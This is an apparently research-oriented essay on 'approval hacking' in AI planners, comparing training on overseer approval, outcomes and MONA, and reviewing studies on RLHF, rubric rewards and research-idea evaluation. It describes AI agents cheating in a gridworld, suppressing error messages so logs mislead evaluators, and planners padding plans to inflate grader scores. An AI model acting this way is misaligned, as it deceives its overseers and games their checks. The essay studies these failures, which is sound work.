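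It isn't yet clear how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer that developers could build. In data from the grid with the camera, released with the original MONA study, a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training with perfect approval, it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same grid but replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

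Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems right, since the run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million. Too little training could also explain why an agent that has hardly learned to push boxes doesn't cheat. One of Heath's classifiers learned to recognise cheating from labelled examples, which developers wouldn't have for an exploit they hadn't discovered.

Even with a good overseer, MONA discourages plans whose merits the overseer can't see, including some excellent ones. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought AI systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

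### Wrong expectations and misleading outcomes

In response to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy. But they expect it to be safer for future systems to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving human evaluators better tools.

The experimental results are compatible because the two teams studied different weaknesses. In the shop, the chatbot could easily manipulate the customer's expectations but couldn't change a television's features, so showing the customer the outcome corrected the feedback. In the loan environment, the outcome measure wrongly rewarded decisions based on nationality, and outcome-based approval passed that fault on to the agent. In both experiments, a fixed model acted on what the trained model wrote, and whether this helped depended largely on what the final score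 rewarded.

Both weaknesses could appear in the database migration. Suppose the company trains its planner on the time each migration takes and the number of lost files that staff report in the following year. Plan B may now lose its advantage, because its missing recovery test can lead to reported losses. But a planner could do better with a plan that skips the test and also changes the reporting form so that staff record lost files as user errors. The planner needs both changes, because skipping the test saves time and the new form keeps the resulting losses out of the count. An overseer who approved steps one at a time would see little reason to reward the new form, unless the planner gave her a convincing one.

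The choice between judging plans by foresight and judging them by outcomes therefore depends on whether the planner can more easily manipulate the reviewer's expectations or the measure of success. Outcomes are the better signal when someone outside the planner's control measures them and they cover most of what the company cares about. Foresight is safer when the planner can affect the measurement and the reviewer understands each step of the plan.

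Farquhar and colleagues place the possible sources of approval on a scale. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether a step would help her complete the task herself. At the other end, she waits for the actual result, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Simulations come in between. A simulator offers some protection if it leaves out the parts of the real world that an agent could tamper with, such as the company's reporting form, but one that leaves out too much will also miss real failures. Delegating the forecast to experts or a prediction market doesn't fully remove the risk of approving a bad plan, because the forecast might correctly predict that a plan will score well without revealing that it does so by cheating.

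A company could also use outcomes to train its reviewers but not to reward the planner. If several migrations without a recovery test ended in lost data, reviewers could learn to reject later plans that omit the test. The planner would then train on approval from reviewers who can better foresee a plan's results. Outcomes would still influence the planner, but only through lessons that a person had understood and accepted, so a trick with the reporting form would be less likely to earn approval. This would work slowly, and only if the company found out that the data was lost and connected the loss to the plan.

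## Plans whose success is never measured

A company can lose the chance to learn from a plan's results in several ways, and better record-keeping solves only some of them.

### How results go missing

Most obviously, nobody may carry out the plan, as with plan A when the company chooses plan B.

Some goals have no agreed measure. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on selecting people for medical training, calls this the criterion problem and notes that researchers have often used supervisors' ratings as the outcome because there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor. A plan to improve cooperation between two departments has the same problem. If a company asks managers a year later whether cooperation has improved, it is checking one kind of approval against another, and a plan that flatters managers may do well on both. Without an outcome independent of people's opinions, it is hard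 even to define approval hacking. The company can still measure parts of the goal, such as how long one department waits for an answer from the other.

Results may also arrive after the people who approved the plan have left. If a quarter of a company's reviewers change jobs each year and a fault takes three years to appear, only about 42% of those who approved the plan will still be there. With a good archive, the company could trace the fault to the plan, but the people who learned of it would often not be the ones who approved it.

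Finally, a company may learn a plan's result quickly without knowing how much of it was due to the plan, the people who carried it out, or luck. Luck alone can make a reviewer look competent. If half of all plans would succeed, a reviewer who approved 20 at random would see 12 or more succeed about a quarter of the time.

### Twenty approved plans and eighty rejected ones

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave computer scientists their name for the first of these difficulties, and it uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anybody sees, and the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

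Suppose reviewers read 100 plans and approve 20, of which 12 succeed. We can't tell from this 60% success rate whether the review helped, because nobody tried the other 80 plans.

| Rejected plans that would have succeeded | Success rate of all 100 plans | Effect of review on success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 80 | 28% | 32 points higher | 11% |
| 48 of 80 | 60% | none | 20% |
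| 72 of 80 | 84% | 24 points lower | 50% |

The company's records fit every row equally well. They also fit any false positive rate from 9% (if all the rejected plans would have failed) to 100% (if they would all have succeeded).

The company could guess how the rejected plans would have done by looking at similar approved plans. But reviewers may have rejected them for unrecorded reasons, such as a bad experience with one of the suppliers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using cases where experts decide consistently, on the assumption that consistency indicates correctness. That assumption is risky when approval hacking is the concern, because if every reviewer likes short plans, they may all reject plan A.

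D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this problem while advising a company that made small loans. He could check an AI system's decisions when it was stricter than the loan officers, because the company had repayment records for those borrowers. When the system was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no record to check. An AI reviewer of plans would present the same problem. Suppose it would have approved 25 of the 100 plans, including 15 that the human reviewers approved, and 10 of those 15 succeeded. Nobody tried the other 10 plans, so the AI reviewer's success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and no one can tell whether it would have beaten the humans' 60%.

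It is easier to compare two groups of reviewers whose decisions the company follows. D'Amour explains a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial can show which of two such groups decides better, even though the outcomes of rejected cases remain unknown. Suppose the company divides 200 plans at random into two equal piles. Strict reviewers approve 20 plans from one pile, and 12 succeed. Lenient reviewers approve 50 from the other, and 25 succeed. Apart from chance, both piles contain the same number of good plans, so the lenient group rejected 13 fewer good plans and approved 17 more bad ones. Lenient review is therefore better if missing a good plan is more than about 1.3 times as bad as approving a bad one. This assumes that a plan's outcome doesn't depend on who approved it.

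The calculation doesn't work for comparing a planner before and after training, because training may change how many of its plans are good. But the company can still spot a strong warning sign of approval hacking without trying any rejected plans. If approvals rise from 20 to 30 per hundred plans while successes stay at 12, the extra approvals have, on balance, gone to plans that failed. The company can't tell from this whether the planner has stopped offering good plans or the reviewers have started rejecting them.

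### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even when someone carries out a plan, the people judging it may see only some of the results. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF in this situation. In the paper's model, an evaluator compares two runs of an AI system. She forms a belief about what happened in each run from the part she can see, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to make its runs look good to her.

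In one of their examples, an agent is supposed to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

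As an invented example, suppose installation works half the time, and a success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Installing normally is then worth 3 points on average, and suppressing errors is worth 2. An evaluator who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt will value it at −3. She therefore values suppressing errors at 3.5 points, so RLHF teaches the agent to do it, even though installing normally is better. If she thought a hidden failure was more than twice as likely as no attempt, installing normally would look better to her, and the agent would learn to do that instead.

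Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a run's overestimation error as how much better it looks to the evaluator than it is, or zero if the evaluator doesn't overrate it. Its underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if the evaluator doesn't underrate it. A system shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference system, its runs look better on average and have a higher average overestimation error. In the example, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5.

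The paper also identifies a less obvious failure, overjustification, in which a system reduces the underestimation error but actually performs worse. An agent might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because the evaluator would otherwise doubt that the agent had installed anything. A planner could do the same by adding weekly progress reports that take engineers away from the migration.

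Their main theorem compares a system that is optimal according to RLHF but not in reality with one that is optimal in reality but not according to RLHF. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any system, averaged over its runs,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The RLHF-trained system looks better than the other one but is worse, so the left side is larger for it. The right side can be larger only if the trained system has more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both.

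The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that the evaluator's choices follow a standard formula based on the values she expects. It also starts from a case in which RLHF has picked the wrong system, so it describes how RLHF can fail but not how often. The accompanying experiments used a simulated evaluator in two toy examples like the one above.

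Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log. This produced the best behaviour in three of four tests, though the researchers attribute one of those results to luck. The method can't always work, because if two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator, no number of comparisons will reveal how much she values each.

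A reviewer choosing among plans sees even less than this evaluator, since nothing has happened yet. The theorem doesn't strictly cover her, because it assumes that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on what the AI system says. This assumption excludes cases such as an AI asset manager that falsely reports gains. The reviewer has only the planner's text, which probably gives the planner more room to mislead.

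More hopefully, Lang and colleagues find that an evaluator who knew exactly how a system behaves, and who reasoned perfectly, would give correct feedback on average even if she observed nothing. A reviewer who knew that this planner promises nightly backups whether or not anyone can restore them would ignore the promise. In practice, she would have to learn this from the planner's record.

### When experience makes a reviewer better

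Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people who judge well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. What the expert can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens later, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and nurses who care for newborns meet these conditions fairly well. An earlier review found that experienced people performed poorly in professions including stockbroking, personnel selection and college admissions. Personnel selectors and admissions officers choose among candidates, as plan reviewers do, and rarely learn how the rejected ones would have done.

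Feedback doesn't always lower people's confidence. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

A reviewer's skill may also cover only part of a plan. Engineers find out within hours whether a data transfer worked, so they can learn to judge those steps well, but they seldom see anyone try to restore an old backup. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals struggle to tell where their expertise ends, and that their confidence is a poor guide. An engineer who is rightly sure about the transfer may therefore be just as sure about the backups, with much less reason.

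Training a planner on approval can undermine the stable relationships between a plan's features and its quality that reviewers' expertise depends on. For example, reviewers may have learned to trust a careful paragraph on risks because it came mostly from careful planners. If a planner then learns that reviewers like such paragraphs, it will put one in every plan, and the reviewers' experience will mislead them.

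Results can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein tell of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the ones he suspected. A company does something similar if it gives its favourite plan the best engineers and the largest budget. The plan succeeds, and the reviewers conclude that they have good judgement.

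Honest results still accumulate slowly. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a planner's approved plans succeed 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Even with perfect reasoning, she would need nearly 40 results on average to be 95% sure which rate was correct. At four migrations a year, that would take more than nine years, and the developer would probably have replaced the planner several times by then.

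Kahneman and Klein suggest the premortem, an exercise that doesn't require any results. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Somebody reading plan B might well write that the backups turned out to be useless. But the exercise draws on what the team already knows, so it won't help with a fault that nobody on the team has encountered.

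### Trusting an adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied track records that were much easier to judge than a planner's. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether it changed the participant's mind.

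In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The chatbot won the final argument 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not, and some saw only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. This time the final question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded people in conversation.

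| | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did the chatbot no detectable harm.

In the first four conversations, when the chatbot disagreed with participants who received no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They rejected many of its errors, but those errors didn't lower their trust in it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. A reviewer might likewise reject a foolish step in a plan and still trust the planner about the rest.

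Feedback didn't fully solve the problem. In the first experiment, people who had just watched the chatbot fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

The participants had less reason to be careful than a company choosing a migration plan. They earned nothing for correct answers, most were students, and each experiment took a single session. The chatbot also argued for wrong answers on purpose, and the questions had only two options. But participants with feedback immediately learned from a trustworthy source whether each piece of advice was right, which no reviewer of plans can expect. In a fourth experiment, the chatbot won 83% of arguments in the first conversation, before it had any track record. If people treat planners the same way, a new planner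 will start with considerable trust and lose it only when its failures become known.

### Does an unmeasured outcome strengthen the incentive to please?

The tasks in Wen and colleagues' experiment had correct answers, but approval hacking arose anyway because the reward in the main training runs did not depend on those answers. The experiment therefore does not show that a planner has more to gain from pleasing reviewers when nobody will ever measure its success.

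If two companies train identical planners on identical approvals, and one company also measures how every plan turns out but never uses the results in training, the two planners will end up the same.

Once somebody looks at the results, the company that records whether plans succeed may discover that its reviewers now approve more plans that fail. It can then change the reward, warn the reviewers or go back to an earlier version of the planner. The other company sees only that approval is rising and will probably take this for progress. Without outcomes, it can't detect approval hacking and correct it, but within a single training run the planner has the same incentive to win approval at both companies.

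Over many runs, the lack of correction does affect the incentive. Reviewers who have seen backups fail will stop rewarding a reassuring paragraph about them, so the next planner will gain less by writing one, but reviewers who never find out will keep rewarding it. A company that measures outcomes is also likely to include some of them in the reward eventually, which creates the different risks of training on hindsight.

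Information missing when the reviewer gives her rating can strengthen the incentive immediately. In the CUDA example, the suppressed error message changed the rating itself. The incentive also strengthens if the planner can't find out which plan is better, as with the question-answering model that saw only a fragment of the passage.

Whether anyone measures a plan's outcome later is separate from whether a reviewer can judge the plan beforehand. A reviewer can judge a seating plan for a new office quite well from the floor plan, even if nobody ever asks the staff how they like it. A company might test every migrated database a year after the move, but only after it had already trained its planner on thousands of approvals from reviewers who didn't know whether the backups worked.

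## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

A research proposal is a plan, and carrying it out can show whether its reviewers were right. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out 43 proposals, 24 written by a language model and 19 by human experts. Reviewers had scored all 43 in an earlier study, so those scores could be compared with the ones the finished projects received.

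The proposals were about prompting, which means wording a language model's instructions to get better answers, such as more accurate or less biased ones. Each set out a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback in case the experiments went badly.

### From proposal to finished project

Participants named their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each participant an anonymous proposal on one of them. Participants had three months to carry out the project, spent 103 hours on it on average and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Another 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

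| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 to 4.90 | 5.78 to 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 to 4.48 | 5.65 to 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 to 4.78 | 6.00 to 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 to 3.97 | 5.38 to 3.41 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly further, but the final differences were not significant when each project counted once. A test that counted every review separately favoured the human ideas on most measures, but it treated several reviews of the same project as independent. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading, but only weakly supports the claim that they were worse.

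Scores given before execution also poorly predicted the scores individual projects received afterward. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. With only 24 AI projects, the true correlation for AI ideas could plausibly be between about −0.25 and 0.54, so the reviewers may have had some foresight that the study was too small to detect.

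The later scores still depend on reviewers' opinions, so they are hindsight judgements rather than outcomes in the strict sense. The effectiveness score comes closest to an outcome, since it reflects whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments. The AI and human ideas seem to have been carried out about equally well. Reviewers gave both almost the same scores for following the original proposal and for code quality, although people spent 94 hours on average on AI ideas and 113 on human ideas. A third of the 66 people who started didn't finish. Si and colleagues attribute all but one of these cases to personal reasons, and the other to an idea too vague to carry out.

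### What the first reviewers missed

Reviewers who read only the proposals rarely commented on experimental details, and they almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons, heavy computing needs and methods that would work only in narrow cases. Reviewers of the finished projects raised all of these. They complained that one method had been compared only with the simplest alternatives, that another needed a lot of computing power, and that a third was hardly better than a basic instruction to show empathy.

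Some of these faults were visible in the proposals. A careful reader could have checked which alternatives the author planned to test against, just as a reviewer of the database migration could have noticed that plan B had no recovery test. But nobody could have told from a proposal alone whether its method would work, so more careful review would have helped with only some of the problems.

The researchers who carried out the proposals also fixed problems in them, making about three changes to each. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, so the researcher dropped that experiment. In other proposals, researchers added stronger comparisons or chose more suitable measures. The AI ideas' scores still fell. The fall may have been larger than it would be in ordinary research, where people abandon or rework a method that fails, because these researchers weren't allowed to change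 the core method.

AI reviewers might catch some of what people miss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 manuscripts submitted to *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from an agent based on GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers may offer less variety than its size suggests. The AI reviewers also had finished manuscripts, often with code, and might do worse with a plan.

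### Why the AI ideas lost more

One possible explanation is that the AI proposals were more persuasive, though writing style can't account for much of this. The proposals and first scores came from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which used a model to rewrite all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts then did no better than chance at telling AI ideas from human ones.

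The content of the AI proposals may still have been more persuasive. They averaged about 1,190 words, compared with about 900 for human ones, and some included plans that were hard to carry out. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six projects based on AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, while none based on human ideas did. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' effectiveness score still fell by 1.92 points, compared with 1.88 when they were included, so the missing evaluations explain little of the drop.

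*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) offers some further evidence that judging ideas by their text alone can mislead. Li and Chen compared rewrites of 26 research ideas with the originals, which had already been carried out. A judge that saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases. Nobody tested the rewrites, though, so some of them may really have been better.

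Selection is another possible cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the distinct ones by repeatedly comparing pairs, and the highest-ranked ideas went to the reviewers. Si and colleagues had tested this ranker on submissions to a machine-learning conference, where it distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones 71% of the time. The AI ideas had therefore been selected for predicted approval, whereas each human author had submitted one idea.

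Under the optimizer's curse, the ranker's scores for the winning ideas would tend to be too high. But the reviewers scored those ideas afresh, so their scores would be inflated only if the reviewers shared the ranker's errors. There is little sign that they did. Si and colleagues found that the ranker and the reviewers agreed 53% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which were among the worst, compared with 50% for guessing. However, this check used only ideas that reached the reviewers, so it doesn't rule out shared errors among the ideas that the ranker discarded.

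Chance also affected which proposals people carried out. The AI ideas in the execution study had an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 AI ideas chosen by the ranker and 5.57 for a second set of 49 chosen by one of the researchers. The human ideas that people carried out averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. The AI ideas therefore led by 1.17 points among the executed projects but by only 0.38 to 0.47 points in the full sets. If luck in scoring caused all of this difference, new reviewers would have reduced the lead by as much as 0.8 points even without any experiments. The lead actually changed by 1.83 points, so this kind of luck probably explains less than half of the change.

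The remaining explanation is that the AI ideas looked novel but were weaker than they seemed. In the earlier study, the overall score correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Some reviewers also assumed a proposal would succeed when they scored it. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper".

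Scoring ideas as if they will succeed favours long shots. Suppose any idea that fails deserves a 2. A bold idea deserves an 8 if it works and has a 20% chance of working, while a modest idea deserves a 6 if it works and has a 70% chance. The bold idea's expected score is 3.2 and the modest idea's is 4.8, but a reviewer who assumes success will prefer the bold one. A planner could exploit this by proposing more ambitious methods without making them any more likely to work.

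This is the most plausible explanation for much of the drop, but the data can't cleanly separate it from persuasion, since the way an idea is written up can make it seem novel. The one-point fall in novelty scores for AI ideas is also ambiguous, because a method doesn't become less original when it fails. The second group of reviewers may have recognised earlier work once they saw the details, or poor results may have lowered their opinion of every aspect of the work.

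None of this shows approval hacking, because nobody trained a model on these reviewers' approval. A ranker had helped select the AI ideas, but its rankings barely agreed with the reviewers' judgments. The human authors had a more direct incentive to please the reviewers, since Si and colleagues offered a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas with the highest scores. The human ideas were also not their authors' best work. Most authors came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

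The study shows that reviewers can prefer one source of plans without getting better results from it. Training on their approval could reinforce whatever features attracted them, but the experiment doesn't measure how much worse this would make the problem. It is also weak evidence of how current models would compare with people, because the model it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024.

### Planners trained to satisfy a rubric

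Other researchers have trained models to write research plans, using a rubric, or list of criteria, to supply the reward. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model read published papers and extract a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. A second model, Qwen3-30B, then learned to write plans for these goals. A fixed copy of the same model graded its plans with the criteria in front of it, which the planner couldn't see. The reward was

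share of criteria satisfied − 1 if the plan broke the format rules

The format rules limited plans to 750 words. In early experiments without a limit, training made the plans much longer, partly because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion and partly because model judges tend to score longer text higher.

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to see whether people also preferred the trained model's plans. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. They considered it more likely to lead to good results in 73%, but more feasible in only 36% and clearer to carry out in 44%. The trained model's plans were more thorough and more complicated.

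This result may reflect real improvement. The trained model's plans met more of the stated requirements, and the rubrics contain some hindsight because they come from papers on finished research. But the papers mostly report projects that succeeded well enough to be published, so the rubrics can't show which features distinguish successful projects from failed ones. The experts' view that a plan would lead to better results was also a forecast, like the effectiveness scores that predicted so little in the execution study.

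There were clearer signs that the planner had begun to exploit its grader. The grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer kept pace. On cost and effort, the grader's scores rose while Claude's fell. Later plans also contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the grader's scores. They therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results. Experts never compared it with the later versions, so we don't know whether the extra detail would have persuaded people too.

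The trained planners also did well outside their own field. A model trained on medical research goals improved its scores on machine-learning goals by 15%, and it did better on goals from recent preprints than the model trained on preprints. Grader scores alone can't show whether it learned to plan research in general or learned what graders reward in any field.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identified another way for a planner to earn undeserved reward. A language model was asked whether it could infer each criterion from the research question alone, and it could for 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning dataset. In one example from that dataset, the goal calls for a fully automated system and one criterion is that the system must be fully automated. A planner might satisfy that criterion by repeating the request, although Goel and colleagues' grader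 was also told to look for vague proposals and overlooked flaws.

To avoid this, Wang and colleagues based their questions on each paper's goal and background, and their reference answers on its method and experiments. Only 3.7% of the criteria could be inferred from the question. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these criteria raised its average score across five benchmarks from 33.7 to 38.6. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the training criteria and gave these scores, so some of the gain could reflect that model's particular standards for a good plan.

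Neither team measured the plans' success by carrying them out. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and consider expert preference a useful substitute when the AI assists human researchers, who can remove unnecessary steps. Their work shows that training can raise people's approval of plans, but the execution study shows that approval can be a poor guide to results. Nobody seems to have combined the two by training a planner and then carrying out its plans, which would be necessary to observe approval hacking.

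### Predicting which idea will work

If reviewers are poor judges of research ideas, a developer might instead reward ideas that a model predicts will succeed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model can make such predictions. They collected pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods of bypassing a chatbot's safety rules, and recorded which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. The model could search for older papers.

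This system chose the better idea in 77% of pairs. Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models at the time did little better. These scores may slightly understate the models' ability, because each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. A model that was consistent on 80% of pairs and correct on 65% of those would also score 52%.

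Twenty-five experts in language processing judged 45 difficult pairs on topics they knew, with five experts for each pair. The majority verdict was correct for 48.9% of the pairs and the trained system for 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. If we treat the two results as independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the system's advantage is less certain than it looks. The experts' near-chance result is similar to the votes on plans in Planorama, though here each expert spent nine minutes on a pair.

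A planner can more easily exploit reviewers' mistakes if the reviewers share them. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Most of the experts' errors therefore seem to have been individual, which gives a planner little to exploit. In at least one exception, Wen, Si and colleagues report that the experts often favored mathematically complex ideas over simpler ones that worked better, while the trained system was less affected. A planner trained on these experts' approval might therefore learn to add mathematics to its plans.

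The system also did better than chance on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, some of them generated by AI. It was right 63.6% of the time. Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using it to rank ideas or to train models that generate them. Ranking a few ideas seems reasonable at this level of accuracy. Training against the system would be riskier, because a planner could learn to produce ideas that the system overrates. None of the ideas used to check for reliance on superficial features came from a model trained to get high scores from the system.

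Other researchers have since worked on the same problem. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to much smaller models, with eight billion parameters. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) instead has models estimate the score an idea will reach. A numerical estimate would be more useful for choosing among plans than a verdict on which plan is better, because a reviewer could use it to judge whether the better plan is worth its extra cost.

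### Ideas and execution in AI-written economics

AI systems can now carry out some kinds of research, so we can ask whether weaknesses in their papers come from the ideas or the execution. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers produced entirely by AI with 41 human-written papers from two leading journals. To score the ideas, Li had a model condense each paper's abstract and introduction into a short description without results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated how likely the idea was to be exceptional. Another model scored the execution from the full paper.

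The human papers scored higher than the AI papers on both ideas and execution, by 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both measures. Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the difference in quality. That figure is 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90), so it compares two gaps measured with different instruments. It doesn't show that better ideas would remove 71% of the AI papers' disadvantage.

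The idea score also measures predicted approval, because the models were trained on where papers had been published. Papers in leading journals had already won that kind of approval, so they would be expected to score well. The study also compared the whole output of an AI project with a highly selected group of human papers. No human experts judged the papers for the study, and nobody checked whether the idea scores predicted how well the research would turn out.

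Still, one finding suggests a real weakness in the AI papers' ideas. About 74% of them used the same basic design, compared with 24% of the human papers. This design compares changes over time between a group affected by a policy and a group that wasn't. Li attributes this difference partly to how the AI system searches for topics. A reviewer might find the design sensible in any one paper, and would notice the repetition only after reading many.

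## How human institutions choose among proposals

Governments, research funders and investors have long chosen among proposals from people who gain if theirs is accepted. Some have left records of what proposers promised and what happened years later. Researchers studying AI planners mostly lack such records. The proposers had good reason to learn what reviewers like, though no model was trained on approval in these cases.

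### Promised and actual costs

The best-known records come from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 projects in 20 countries completed between 1927 and 1998. The estimates were those available when decision-makers chose to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. Estimates did not become more accurate over the 70 years.

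Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, set these figures beside traffic forecasts for 208 projects in 14 countries.

| Type of project | Projects in the cost study | Average cost overrun | Actual traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 51.4% lower |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | not given separately |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 9.5% higher |

Both errors in the rail forecasts made projects look better than they were. The road traffic forecasts look more like honest mistakes, because they were too low about as often as too high, though half were wrong by more than 20%.

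When the private company behind the Channel tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus called 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget and revenues were half the forecast. A later evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues used every project for which they could get reliable data, so the 258 projects are not a random sample. They think the true overruns are probably larger, since managers of badly run projects have less reason to share their accounts. That is plausible, although notorious projects may also attract more researchers.

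### Does approval favour misleading estimates?

Flyvbjerg argues that, other things being equal, the projects that look best on paper are those with the most underestimated costs and the most overestimated benefits. These projects win approval and then disappoint the most, a pattern he calls "survival of the un-fittest".

Interviews support part of this account. A British planner said planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to say so, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another interviewee said of project approval, "It's all about passing the test". In the United States, planners, engineers and economists told the researcher Martin Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started.

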